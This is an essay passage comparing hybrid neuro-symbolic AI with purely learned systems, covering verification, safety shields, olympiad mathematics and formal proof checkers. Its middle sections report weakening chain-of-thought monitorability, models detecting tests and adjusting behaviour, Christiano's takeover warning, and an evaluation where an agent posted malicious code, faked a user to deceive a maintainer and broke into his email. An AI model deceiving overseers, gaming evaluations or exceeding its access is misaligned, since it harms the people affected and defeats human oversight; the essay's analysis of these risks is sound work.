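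The EU's AI Act also sets stricter requirements for riskier systems and leaves the technical detail to European standards, as the German economics minister Robert Habeck noted in the 2022 roadmap. The Act became law in 2024, but the European standards bodies missed their original deadline for the supporting standards, and companies could not certify products against unfinished standards. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing the duties for high-risk systems, which were then due to apply from August 2026.

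### What a proof about the rules leaves open

A hybrid system's explanation can accurately describe the rule it applied and still give a false reason. If the digit network that mistakes 1s for 7s is given two 1s, the program correctly answers that they match, but explains that both are 7s.

Explicit rules help most when the network supplies them with facts that a person can verify. If a medical system advises surgery because a growth measures 9 millimetres and the guideline sets the limit at 8, the doctor knows from the explanation which figure to check and can measure the growth on the scan herself. If the network passes on only "malignant, 0.8", she has nothing comparable to measure.

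In *A Survey on Verification and Validation, Testing and Evaluations*, Renkhoff, Feng and colleagues (2024) examined how engineers can check such systems. They separate verification, which means checking that a program meets its specification, from validation, which means checking that it does what its users need. They compare this with the difference between valid and sound arguments in logic. "All animals are birds, all dogs are animals, therefore all dogs are birds" is valid but unsound, because its first premise is false. A hybrid system can also reason validly from a false premise, since the network often supplies the premises.

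Suppose the bank's rule program has been proven correct, but the network reads each document correctly only 98 per cent of the time. If an application needs three documents and the errors are independent, the network reads all three correctly in about 94 per cent of cases (0.98 × 0.98 × 0.98). In about 59 applications out of 1,000, the program receives at least one wrong reading. Some of these errors won't change the decision, but the proof doesn't prevent the ones that do.

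Renkhoff and colleagues conclude that existing methods can partly check the two halves separately, but that some designs need new ones. DeepProbLog, the language behind the digit-adding program, is one of the easier cases because engineers can verify its logic and test its network with deliberately distorted images. The team found no suitable test framework for AlphaGo Zero, a successor to AlphaGo. Its search can choose the right move only if the network has judged the position correctly, and no human player is good enough to label the test positions reliably.

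Another design in the survey makes better use of a proof. Engineers place a "shield", a program derived from formal safety rules, between a learned controller and the machine. The shield replaces any proposed action that would break a rule. For example, if a robot arm must stop when somebody comes within half a metre, the shield can enforce this however badly the controller has learned, provided that it receives the person's correct position. If a neural network has to find the person in a camera image, safety again depends on a learned component. A laser scanner that measures distance directly would reduce that dependence, so the choice of sensor can matter as much as the proof.

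Wahlster's statements about robots show how easy it is to overlook that condition. He told Computerwoche that the new lightweight robots could never injure the people working beside them. In the same interview, he warned that nobody should ever rely completely on complex AI software.

### When systems reason without writing it down

Another possible source of explanations is the intermediate reasoning that many large language models write out before they answer, which developers use to monitor them. If this text reliably showed how a model reached its answer, Wahlster would have a weaker case for adding explicit rules.

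The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) has found that this kind of oversight is becoming less reliable. Developers typically have one AI system review another's actions and written reasoning, according to AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026). Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, report that many of the properties that make this possible are weakening, some faster than the institute expected. One AISI test measured how hard a mathematics problem a model can solve without writing down any steps. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, up from a previous best of about 6 minutes, according to a Chinese news report on the findings, 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026). In *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (Pachocki,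 2026), OpenAI researchers also expect models to become harder to monitor through their written reasoning as they become more capable.

These findings support Wahlster's complaint about learned systems, but they also apply to hybrids built around a language model. In the dairy, such a model could reach an answer internally before querying the knowledge graph. The technician would then see a correct chain of links that had no influence on the answer. To avoid this, engineers would have to take the answer from the graph query and use the model only to word it.

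Certification is also harder when a system can tell that it is being tested. *Expert warns AI could create confusion to undermine governments* (Gibbs, 2026) reports that Paul Christiano, an American researcher who founded the Alignment Research Center, said in November 2026 that AI systems can detect when they are being tested and already adjust their behaviour to what the evaluator appears to want. Car regulators faced a similar problem with Volkswagen, whose diesel software detected emissions tests and reduced emissions while the tests ran. A formal proof has an advantage because it covers the program's behaviour in every situation, not only during the test, but in most hybrids it covers only the symbolic part.

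### Failure, attack, misuse and takeover

The dangers Wahlster listed in 2015 were mostly familiar from computing. He worried about attacks on AI systems, which operators might not notice at once because complex software can misbehave in subtle ways. He also named programming errors and criminal misuse by terrorists or the financial underworld. He said the idea that AI could become independent and threaten humanity was science fiction.

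He based this judgement largely on what AI could not do. In his view, machines had very little common sense, fell short of preschool level in everyday intelligence and could not teach a child to ride a bicycle. He also argued that researchers were building assistants for people, not copies of them. In his 2024 slides, he still answered the question of whether AI was better than humans with "not by a long way". The argument from missing abilities has lost much of its force since 2015, as systems can now reason through hard problems and act on their own. His point about researchers' intentions supports his judgement only if training produces what they intend.

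Christiano doubts that it does. At the Hinton Lectures in Toronto in November 2026, he warned of a high risk of an AI takeover within three years. By this he means that AI systems pursue goals and "call the shots" (quoted in Wells, 2026, *Driverless*), and that people could no more stop them than one person could stop the US military. Christiano helped invent reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains models on people's ratings of their answers. According to *'Sock puppets'* (Field, 2026), the problem is that this training rewards a high score, which is not the same as helping people.

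Christiano gave an example from an AISI safety evaluation. An agent running on Anthropic's Claude posted malicious code on GitHub to complete a task. When a human maintainer got in the way, the agent created a fake user to argue that the code was reasonable, and broke into the maintainer's email.

A hybrid design could have stopped parts of this. A fixed rule could bar the agent from posting to outside projects without the system having to understand the agent's motives, though it would also prevent useful work. A rule against deceiving people is much harder to enforce, because some part of the system has to recognise the deception, and that part would probably be another neural network. Neither rule changes what training has taught the agent to pursue, so an agent with a strong drive to finish its task may look for an action that the rules don't cover.

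Explicit rules can improve training where people can state exactly what they want. A program that checks a sum or a proof is harder to fool than a tired human rater. In *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026), Christiano thinks that better graders and fixes for models that cheat them will help for the next few generations of models, but he gives no single current approach better than even odds of keeping a superintelligence under control. Nobody has a formal definition of helping a customer or treating a maintainer honestly, so a symbolic checker cannot grade those goals directly.

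Christiano's side worries less about the industrial systems that Wahlster usually has in mind. A pump adviser that can only read manuals and answer a technician has few opportunities to take over anything. But that safety comes from its narrow task and limited access, and a purely learned adviser with the same limits would have it too. If engineers gave a hybrid system broad goals, internet access and the ability to act, its reasoning tools could make it more capable without making its goals any safer.

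## The case that learning alone suffices, and the evidence between the two views

Wahlster thinks it makes no sense to have a computer rediscover Maxwell's equations when people can give them to it. Richard Sutton, a computer scientist who pioneered reinforcement learning, holds nearly the opposite view. In *The Bitter Lesson* (2019), he wrote that researchers should build systems that can discover things as people do, instead of filling them with what people have already discovered.

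### "The Bitter Lesson"

Sutton's argument rests on the falling price of computation. Researchers usually work as if their program will always have the same computing power, in which case adding human knowledge is one of the few ways to improve it. But soon after a typical project ends, far more computing power becomes available. Suppose hand-built knowledge makes a program as good as a rival with eight times its computing power. If the price of computation halves every two years, the rival can catch up in six years on the same budget, even if its developers learn nothing more about the subject. The developers of the first program could buy more power too, but Sutton thinks hand-built knowledge tends to complicate a program in ways that make the extra power harder to use.

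Sutton gives four examples. In chess, most researchers tried to capture human understanding of the game, but a program based on massive search beat the world champion in 1997. Programs that combined search with learning from self-play succeeded at Go twenty years later. In speech recognition, statistical programs beat those with built-in knowledge of words and the human vocal tract. In computer vision, deep learning replaced hand-designed descriptions of edges and shapes. Wahlster agrees that data and statistics brought the breakthrough in speech, but he disagrees with Sutton about what should come next.

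In all four examples, success is easy to measure and failure does little harm. A Go program can lose a million games against itself, but a nuclear reactor's operator must avoid even one serious accident. The bank's 35 per cent limit is different again, since the bank chose it and there is nothing to discover. Sutton's lesson is about making systems more capable and doesn't explain how to make them obey a rule someone has set.

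Many people cite the essay in support of ever larger language models, but Sutton has doubts about them. In *Richard Sutton*, he told Patel in September 2025 that these models use massive computation but are also "a way of putting in lots of human knowledge". He expected systems that learn from their own experience to overtake them. In Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, he called language models both a positive and a negative example of his lesson, because the internet's text allowed them to grow but will eventually limit them. He also said that prior knowledge and learning "should be friends", and that they had become enemies only in practice.

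Sutton and Wahlster therefore both find language models inadequate but recommend opposite remedies. Wahlster would add knowledge that people have checked, while Sutton would let the system learn for itself what its actions lead to. Where trial and error is too dangerous, a simulator might help, but Sutton's business partner Khurram Javed objects to such simulators because they depend on human experts to build them. For a reactor, though, the experts' knowledge is probably the best place to start.

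### Hinton and the electric motor

Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, rejects hybrids more bluntly. When Ford (2018) asked him in *Architects of Intelligence* whether the field might need them, Hinton said, "I don't believe hybrid systems are the answer." He compared their advocates to car makers who admit that electric motors work well and then use one to inject petrol into the engine. In his view, advocates of hybrids wanted deep learning to be "a kind of low-level servant" to their symbolic reasoning.

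Hinton's objection comes from his view of how thinking works. He calls it a naive mistake to assume that the mind must use symbols internally because symbols go into it and come out of it. He thinks it uses large patterns of neural activity instead. In a later interview with Mounk, *Geoffrey Hinton on Artificial Intelligence*, he said the logical approach had started at the wrong end. Researchers should first work out perception and intuition, he said, and "reasoning comes next".

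In the loan system, the network is exactly the servant Hinton describes, since it reads the bank statements and a rule program makes the decision. That division of labour is sensible when the decision only involves checking a limit. Hinton's objection is stronger when the reasoning itself needs intuition, such as choosing which of a thousand possible steps might lead to a proof. Hinton said in November 2020 that deep learning would "be able to do everything", according to *Deep Learning Alone Isn’t Getting Us To Human-Like AI*, a Noema essay by the hybrid advocate Gary Marcus. Mathematics has since become a good test of that prediction.

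### Can learned models reason reliably without symbolic parts?

The International Mathematical Olympiad gives school students six new problems each year, worth seven points each. Students must write full proofs in two sessions of four and a half hours.

In 2024, Google DeepMind applied hybrid systems to olympiad mathematics. AlphaGeometry combined a language model with a symbolic deduction engine and solved 25 of 30 past geometry problems (Liu 2026, *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research*). That July, its successor AlphaGeometry 2 and a second system, AlphaProof, together reached silver-medal level. AlphaProof wrote its proofs in Lean, a formal language whose checker accepts a proof only if every step follows from fixed rules. Cline's *DeepSeek wins IMO gold on 12 cents* reports that the problems first had to be translated into Lean, and that some then took up to three days of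 computing.

A year later, OpenAI and DeepMind both reached gold-medal level in ordinary language. Scientific American reported that OpenAI's experimental model worked under the students' time limits without the internet or mathematical software. OpenAI had also declined the organisers' invitation to a version of the contest in Lean. Its researcher Noam Brown, quoted by Willison, said this was because the company was working on general reasoning without "the constraints of Lean". Publicly available models were still much weaker, scoring below 40 per cent on the same problems in *MathArena* (2025).

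Two Chinese companies announced perfect scores at the 2026 International Mathematical Olympiad. RedNote (Xiaohongshu) used a language model, dots-note-3.0, as Chen (2026) reported in *RedNote’s AI model is first to achieve flawless score at maths Olympiad*. Huawei instead used an agent, known in English as Celia, that turns the problems into formal representations and can use programs for symbolic calculation and geometric drawing, according to 钟 (2026), in *华为小艺AI以满分42分摘得IMO 2026金牌，AI智能体首次满分攻克国际数学奥赛*.

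| Year | System | Score out of 42 | Method |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2 | 28 | Learned models with formal proofs and symbolic deduction |
| 2025 | OpenAI's experimental model | 35 | Ordinary language, no tools |
| 2025 | Gemini Deep Think | 35 | Ordinary language |
| 2026 | RedNote's dots-note-3.0 | 42 | Language model; press reports mention no tools |
| 2026 | Huawei's Celia | 42 | Agent with formal representations and symbolic tools |

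The problems change every year, so the scores are not strictly comparable. But the contest doesn't seem to have become much easier, since five of 630 students had perfect scores in 2025 and, according to NDTV's *AI Just Solved One Of World's Toughest School Math Test Perfectly*, seven of 666 did in 2026. OpenAI's 2025 result is the most useful evidence here because it shows that a model can reason at this level without a separate symbolic part. The two perfect scores of 2026 don't favour either view.

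Defenders of hybrid AI had been too pessimistic about what learning could do. In May 2025, *Reasoning in Neurosymbolic AI* (Tran, Mota and d'Avila Garcez, 2025) still described OpenAI's o1 model as persistently poor at multiplication, planning and the ARC puzzles, in which a solver has to infer a rule from a few examples. By July 2026, Claude Opus 5 had scored 97.5 per cent on the first version of ARC and 90.4 per cent on the second, according to ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026). It scored only 30.2 per cent on the third, in which the solver has to explore unfamiliar environments.

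A model can solve very hard problems and still make mistakes that it fails to detect. *An Open Recipe for IMO Gold* (2026) describes Nvidia's Nemotron system, which officially scored 30 points in 2026, one above the gold-medal cutoff. Its internal checkers, which were also learned models, had approved all six of its proofs, but the human graders gave two of them only one point each. An independent jury of models later wrongly approved the same two proofs. Lean would have rejected any formal version of a proof with a gap.

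Research mathematics has the same problem on a larger scale. In October 2026, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts by an internal model. Liu reports that within days three had to be withdrawn because of a sign error and fourteen needed revision. However, better checkers that are themselves based on learning may reduce such errors. OSVerify, a tool that Liu helped to develop, uses one agent to look for errors and another to test whether they are real. Its developers tried it on eleven OpenAI preprints, and it found mistakes in all of them that OpenAI's own model had missed.

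Extra structure around a model also seems to matter less as the model improves. *AutoFyn Technical Report* (2026) compares models running in their makers' coding agents with the same models running in AutoFyn, another program that organises their work. AutoFyn raised GLM 5.2's Olympiad score from 20.7 to 32.0, but raised the score of the stronger GPT-5.6 Sol by only two points. Claude Fable 5 solved every problem with either program. Sutton would expect this pattern, but Fable 5 had the maximum score without AutoFyn, so the contest could not show any further gain. AutoFyn is also not simply a symbolic reasoner.

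A better test would give one model several hundred new problems, with and without a formal checker, on the same computing budget. Human graders would then count the wrong proofs it submitted as finished. If the model almost never submitted one without the checker, mathematics would no longer support the claim that reliable reasoning needs symbolic parts. If it kept submitting wrong proofs and the checker stopped nearly all of them, Wahlster's side would have a strong case.

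### Who gets the credit when software checks the proof?

Both sides can claim some of the same successes. In the case of Go, they agree on how the program works but classify it differently. Sutton counts computer Go as a victory for search and learning, while Chatzikyriakidis and Lappin (2026), in *Neuro-symbolic NLP*, class AlphaGo as neuro-symbolic because they regard its search procedure as symbolic.

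Chatzikyriakidis and Lappin propose a stricter test, under which a language model with a tool counts as neuro-symbolic only if the tool performs formal reasoning or enforces formal guarantees. A proof checker passes, but search engines and ordinary document retrieval fail, although Wahlster recommends connecting language models to internet search as part of his hybrid approach. Following the links in the dairy's knowledge graph should pass if the query applies fixed rules. Running code is a borderline case, since Chatzikyriakidis and Lappin exclude code interpreters in general but include a system that writes Python programs to solve arithmetic problems. Even Belle and Marcus, who defend neuro-symbolic AI, describe it as a "broad church" in *The Future Is Neuro-Symbolic*.

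The question became more important in 2026, when models began to find proofs of famous open problems and software checked them. In July, Anthropic's Levent Alpöge used Claude Fable 5 to disprove the Jacobian conjecture in three or more dimensions. The conjecture concerns polynomial maps, which turn a list of numbers into a new list of the same length using only addition and multiplication. One example turns (x, y) into (x + y², y), and subtracting the square of the second number from the first undoes it. The Jacobian determinant measures how much a map stretches or shrinks space near each point, and in this example it is 1 everywhere. The conjecture was that whenever the determinant is the same non-zero number everywhere, another polynomial map can undo the first. Alpöge's map has a constant, non-zero determinant but sends different points to the same place, so nothing can undo it. Liu reports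 that researchers verified the counterexample in the proof checker Isabelle within a day. The two-dimensional case remains open.

In August, OpenAI released its model Astra's results on ten open problems in mathematics and theoretical computer science, with a Lean proof for each. Astra showed that some groups are not sofic. A group is a collection of operations that can be combined and undone, such as the rotations of a cube, and it is sofic if shufflings of finite sets can approximate it to any desired accuracy. Astra also disproved Connes's rigidity conjecture, which held that certain infinite groups can be recovered from algebras built out of them. According to Liu, researchers in the field raised the possibility that key ideas came from their own unpublished work. A proof checker cannot settle that question, because it tests only whether a proof is correct.

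Sutton's supporters can point out that learned models helped to find these results, and that a checker contains no guidance on how to find a proof. Sutton told Patel that mathematics suits such models because a proof can give them a real goal. Wahlster's supporters can reply that the checker applies explicit rules of logic. Proofs in Lean can also draw on Mathlib, a library of definitions and theorems that volunteers have written out. This library looks very much like the hand-built knowledge bases of the 1980s.

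The results differ in how much they depend on the checker. In May 2026, an OpenAI model disproved a conjecture by Paul Erdős about how many pairs of points in a plane can lie exactly one unit apart. Nine mathematicians verified and explained the argument, so it could stand without a formal proof. The Jacobian counterexample could too, because it is an explicit map, and anyone with algebra software can calculate its determinant and check that it sends two points to the same place. But people can trust the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which Alpöge found with Claude in November, only because a symbolic program has checked it. Liu puts the Lean version at about 17 million lines, or some 340,000 pages at fifty lines a page, with only a short explanatory note.

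Even a perfect proof checker can accept a proof of the wrong theorem. In Lean, subtraction of natural numbers stops at zero, so 2 − 3 equals 0. The statement "a − b is never negative" is therefore true for Lean's natural numbers, although it is false in ordinary arithmetic. Liu reports a similar dispute over OpenAI's proof on the forced Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the flow of a fluid under an outside force. Critics questioned whether its formal statement matched the original problem. *Magenta* (2026), a system that joins informal reasoning to Lean, includes a final judge that compares the formal proof with the original problem and the informal solution. Lean cannot make that comparison because one side of it is in ordinary language.

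Learned models also produce symbols of their own. Opus 5 translated some ARC puzzles into algebraic notation and wrote equations for reflections while solving them, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol*. Chatzikyriakidis and Lappin place such purely learned reasoning outside their classification because no separate part enforces the rules.

An experiment could show how much the symbolic part contributes to discovery, though it could not settle what "hybrid" should mean. Developers would train two copies of a model with the same computing power and give only one feedback from proof checkers. If both copies found new arguments equally often, the checker would only be verifying results. If the copy without feedback found far fewer, symbolic reasoning would be part of how these models learn to discover proofs.

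### Should engineers build knowledge in or keep it separate?

Chatzikyriakidis and Lappin distinguish two ways of combining the methods. An injective design puts symbolic knowledge inside the neural network, through its structure or its training. A federative design keeps the network and the symbolic program separate and lets them exchange results. For example, building the bank's 35 per cent limit into the network's layers would be injective, while leaving it in a separate rule program would be federative.

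The two researchers conclude that federative designs do better, although most research has gone into injective ones. Their survey includes these results:

| Design | System and task | Reported result |
|---|---|---|
| Injective | Syntax-BERT, general language tests | 1 to 2 per cent better |
| Injective | Tree-LSTM, rating the sentiment of sentences | 51.0 instead of 46.4 per cent correct |
| Injective | Compositional Program Generator, turning commands into actions | 100 per cent correct from 14 examples; a neural network needed nearly 17,000 |
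| Federative | LINC, logical conclusions | 10 per cent better than GPT-4 |
| Federative | PAL, school arithmetic | 15 per cent better than the language model PaLM-540B |
| Federative | DSR-LM, deduction | Over 20 per cent better than purely neural systems |
| Federative | Rhyme checker, Greek poetry | 73.1 per cent valid poems instead of under 4 |

PAL shows why it can help for a language model to interpret a problem without also doing the arithmetic. If someone buys three boxes of twelve eggs and uses seven, the model writes the program "3 × 12 − 7", and the computer runs it and gets 29. Similarly, in LINC, a fairly small language model translates sentences into logic and a theorem prover draws the conclusions.

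The comparison is less clear than the table makes it look. As Chatzikyriakidis and Lappin admit, researchers usually test injective systems on broad language tasks, where any change to a network improves results by only 1 or 2 per cent, and federative systems on puzzles that suit formal logic. Many of the purely learned rivals are also old. GPT-4 appeared in 2023, and the leading models can now do school arithmetic reliably. Injective designs do very well when the built-in structure matches the task, as it does for the command program in the table. DeepProbLog, the language behind the digit-adding program, is another success and is classed as injective in the survey, although its network and its addition rule remain easy to tell apart.

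Some of the findings support Sutton. The small advantage from injected grammar often disappears when the network gets more training data, presumably because it learns the same patterns from examples. According to the survey, neither design has a clear advantage against deliberately misleading inputs, and both remain vulnerable to spurious correlations, one of the problems on Wahlster's list. The federative results are more favorable to Wahlster, since his proposal keeps the knowledge graph outside the language model, where people can check it.

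Garcez, one of the most persistent defenders of neuro-symbolic AI, prefers a closer connection. Tran, Garcez and their colleagues want developers to extract symbolic descriptions from a network as it learns, reason formally about them, and put the resulting knowledge back into the network. Their Logical Boltzmann Machine translates a logical formula into a network that gives each combination of true and false values a number, called its energy. The combinations that satisfy the formula have the lowest energy, so the network can reason by searching for low values. It learned better than the three systems it was compared with (one symbolic, one neural and one neuro-symbolic) on five of seven data sets.

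However, they would not treat a benchmark result as decisive, because they want guarantees that the reasoning is correct, which a high score cannot provide. This is a good reply to Sutton where a single error could do serious harm, though a guarantee about the logic does not cover facts that a network has misread. Muskaan Chopra, a researcher whom Müller interviewed, makes a more practical case for rule-based models as the backbone of a system. Her eye-screening system, which uses rules to determine when a clinician takes over, is a federative arrangement.

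A fair test would compare a purely learned system, an injective one and a federative one on the same tasks, with the same data and computing power, and repeat the comparison with larger and larger models. If Sutton's lesson holds, the advantage of built-in knowledge will shrink as the models grow. Wahlster's case requires at least one of the hybrids to keep outperforming the purely learned system, especially where data are scarce. Chatzikyriakidis and Lappin wrote in May 2026 that nobody had yet built a federative system on the scale of the leading language models. By their definition, a leading model that works with Lean is a federative system, so the proofs of the following months show that such systems can work at that scale, but not how well the same models would have done without Lean.
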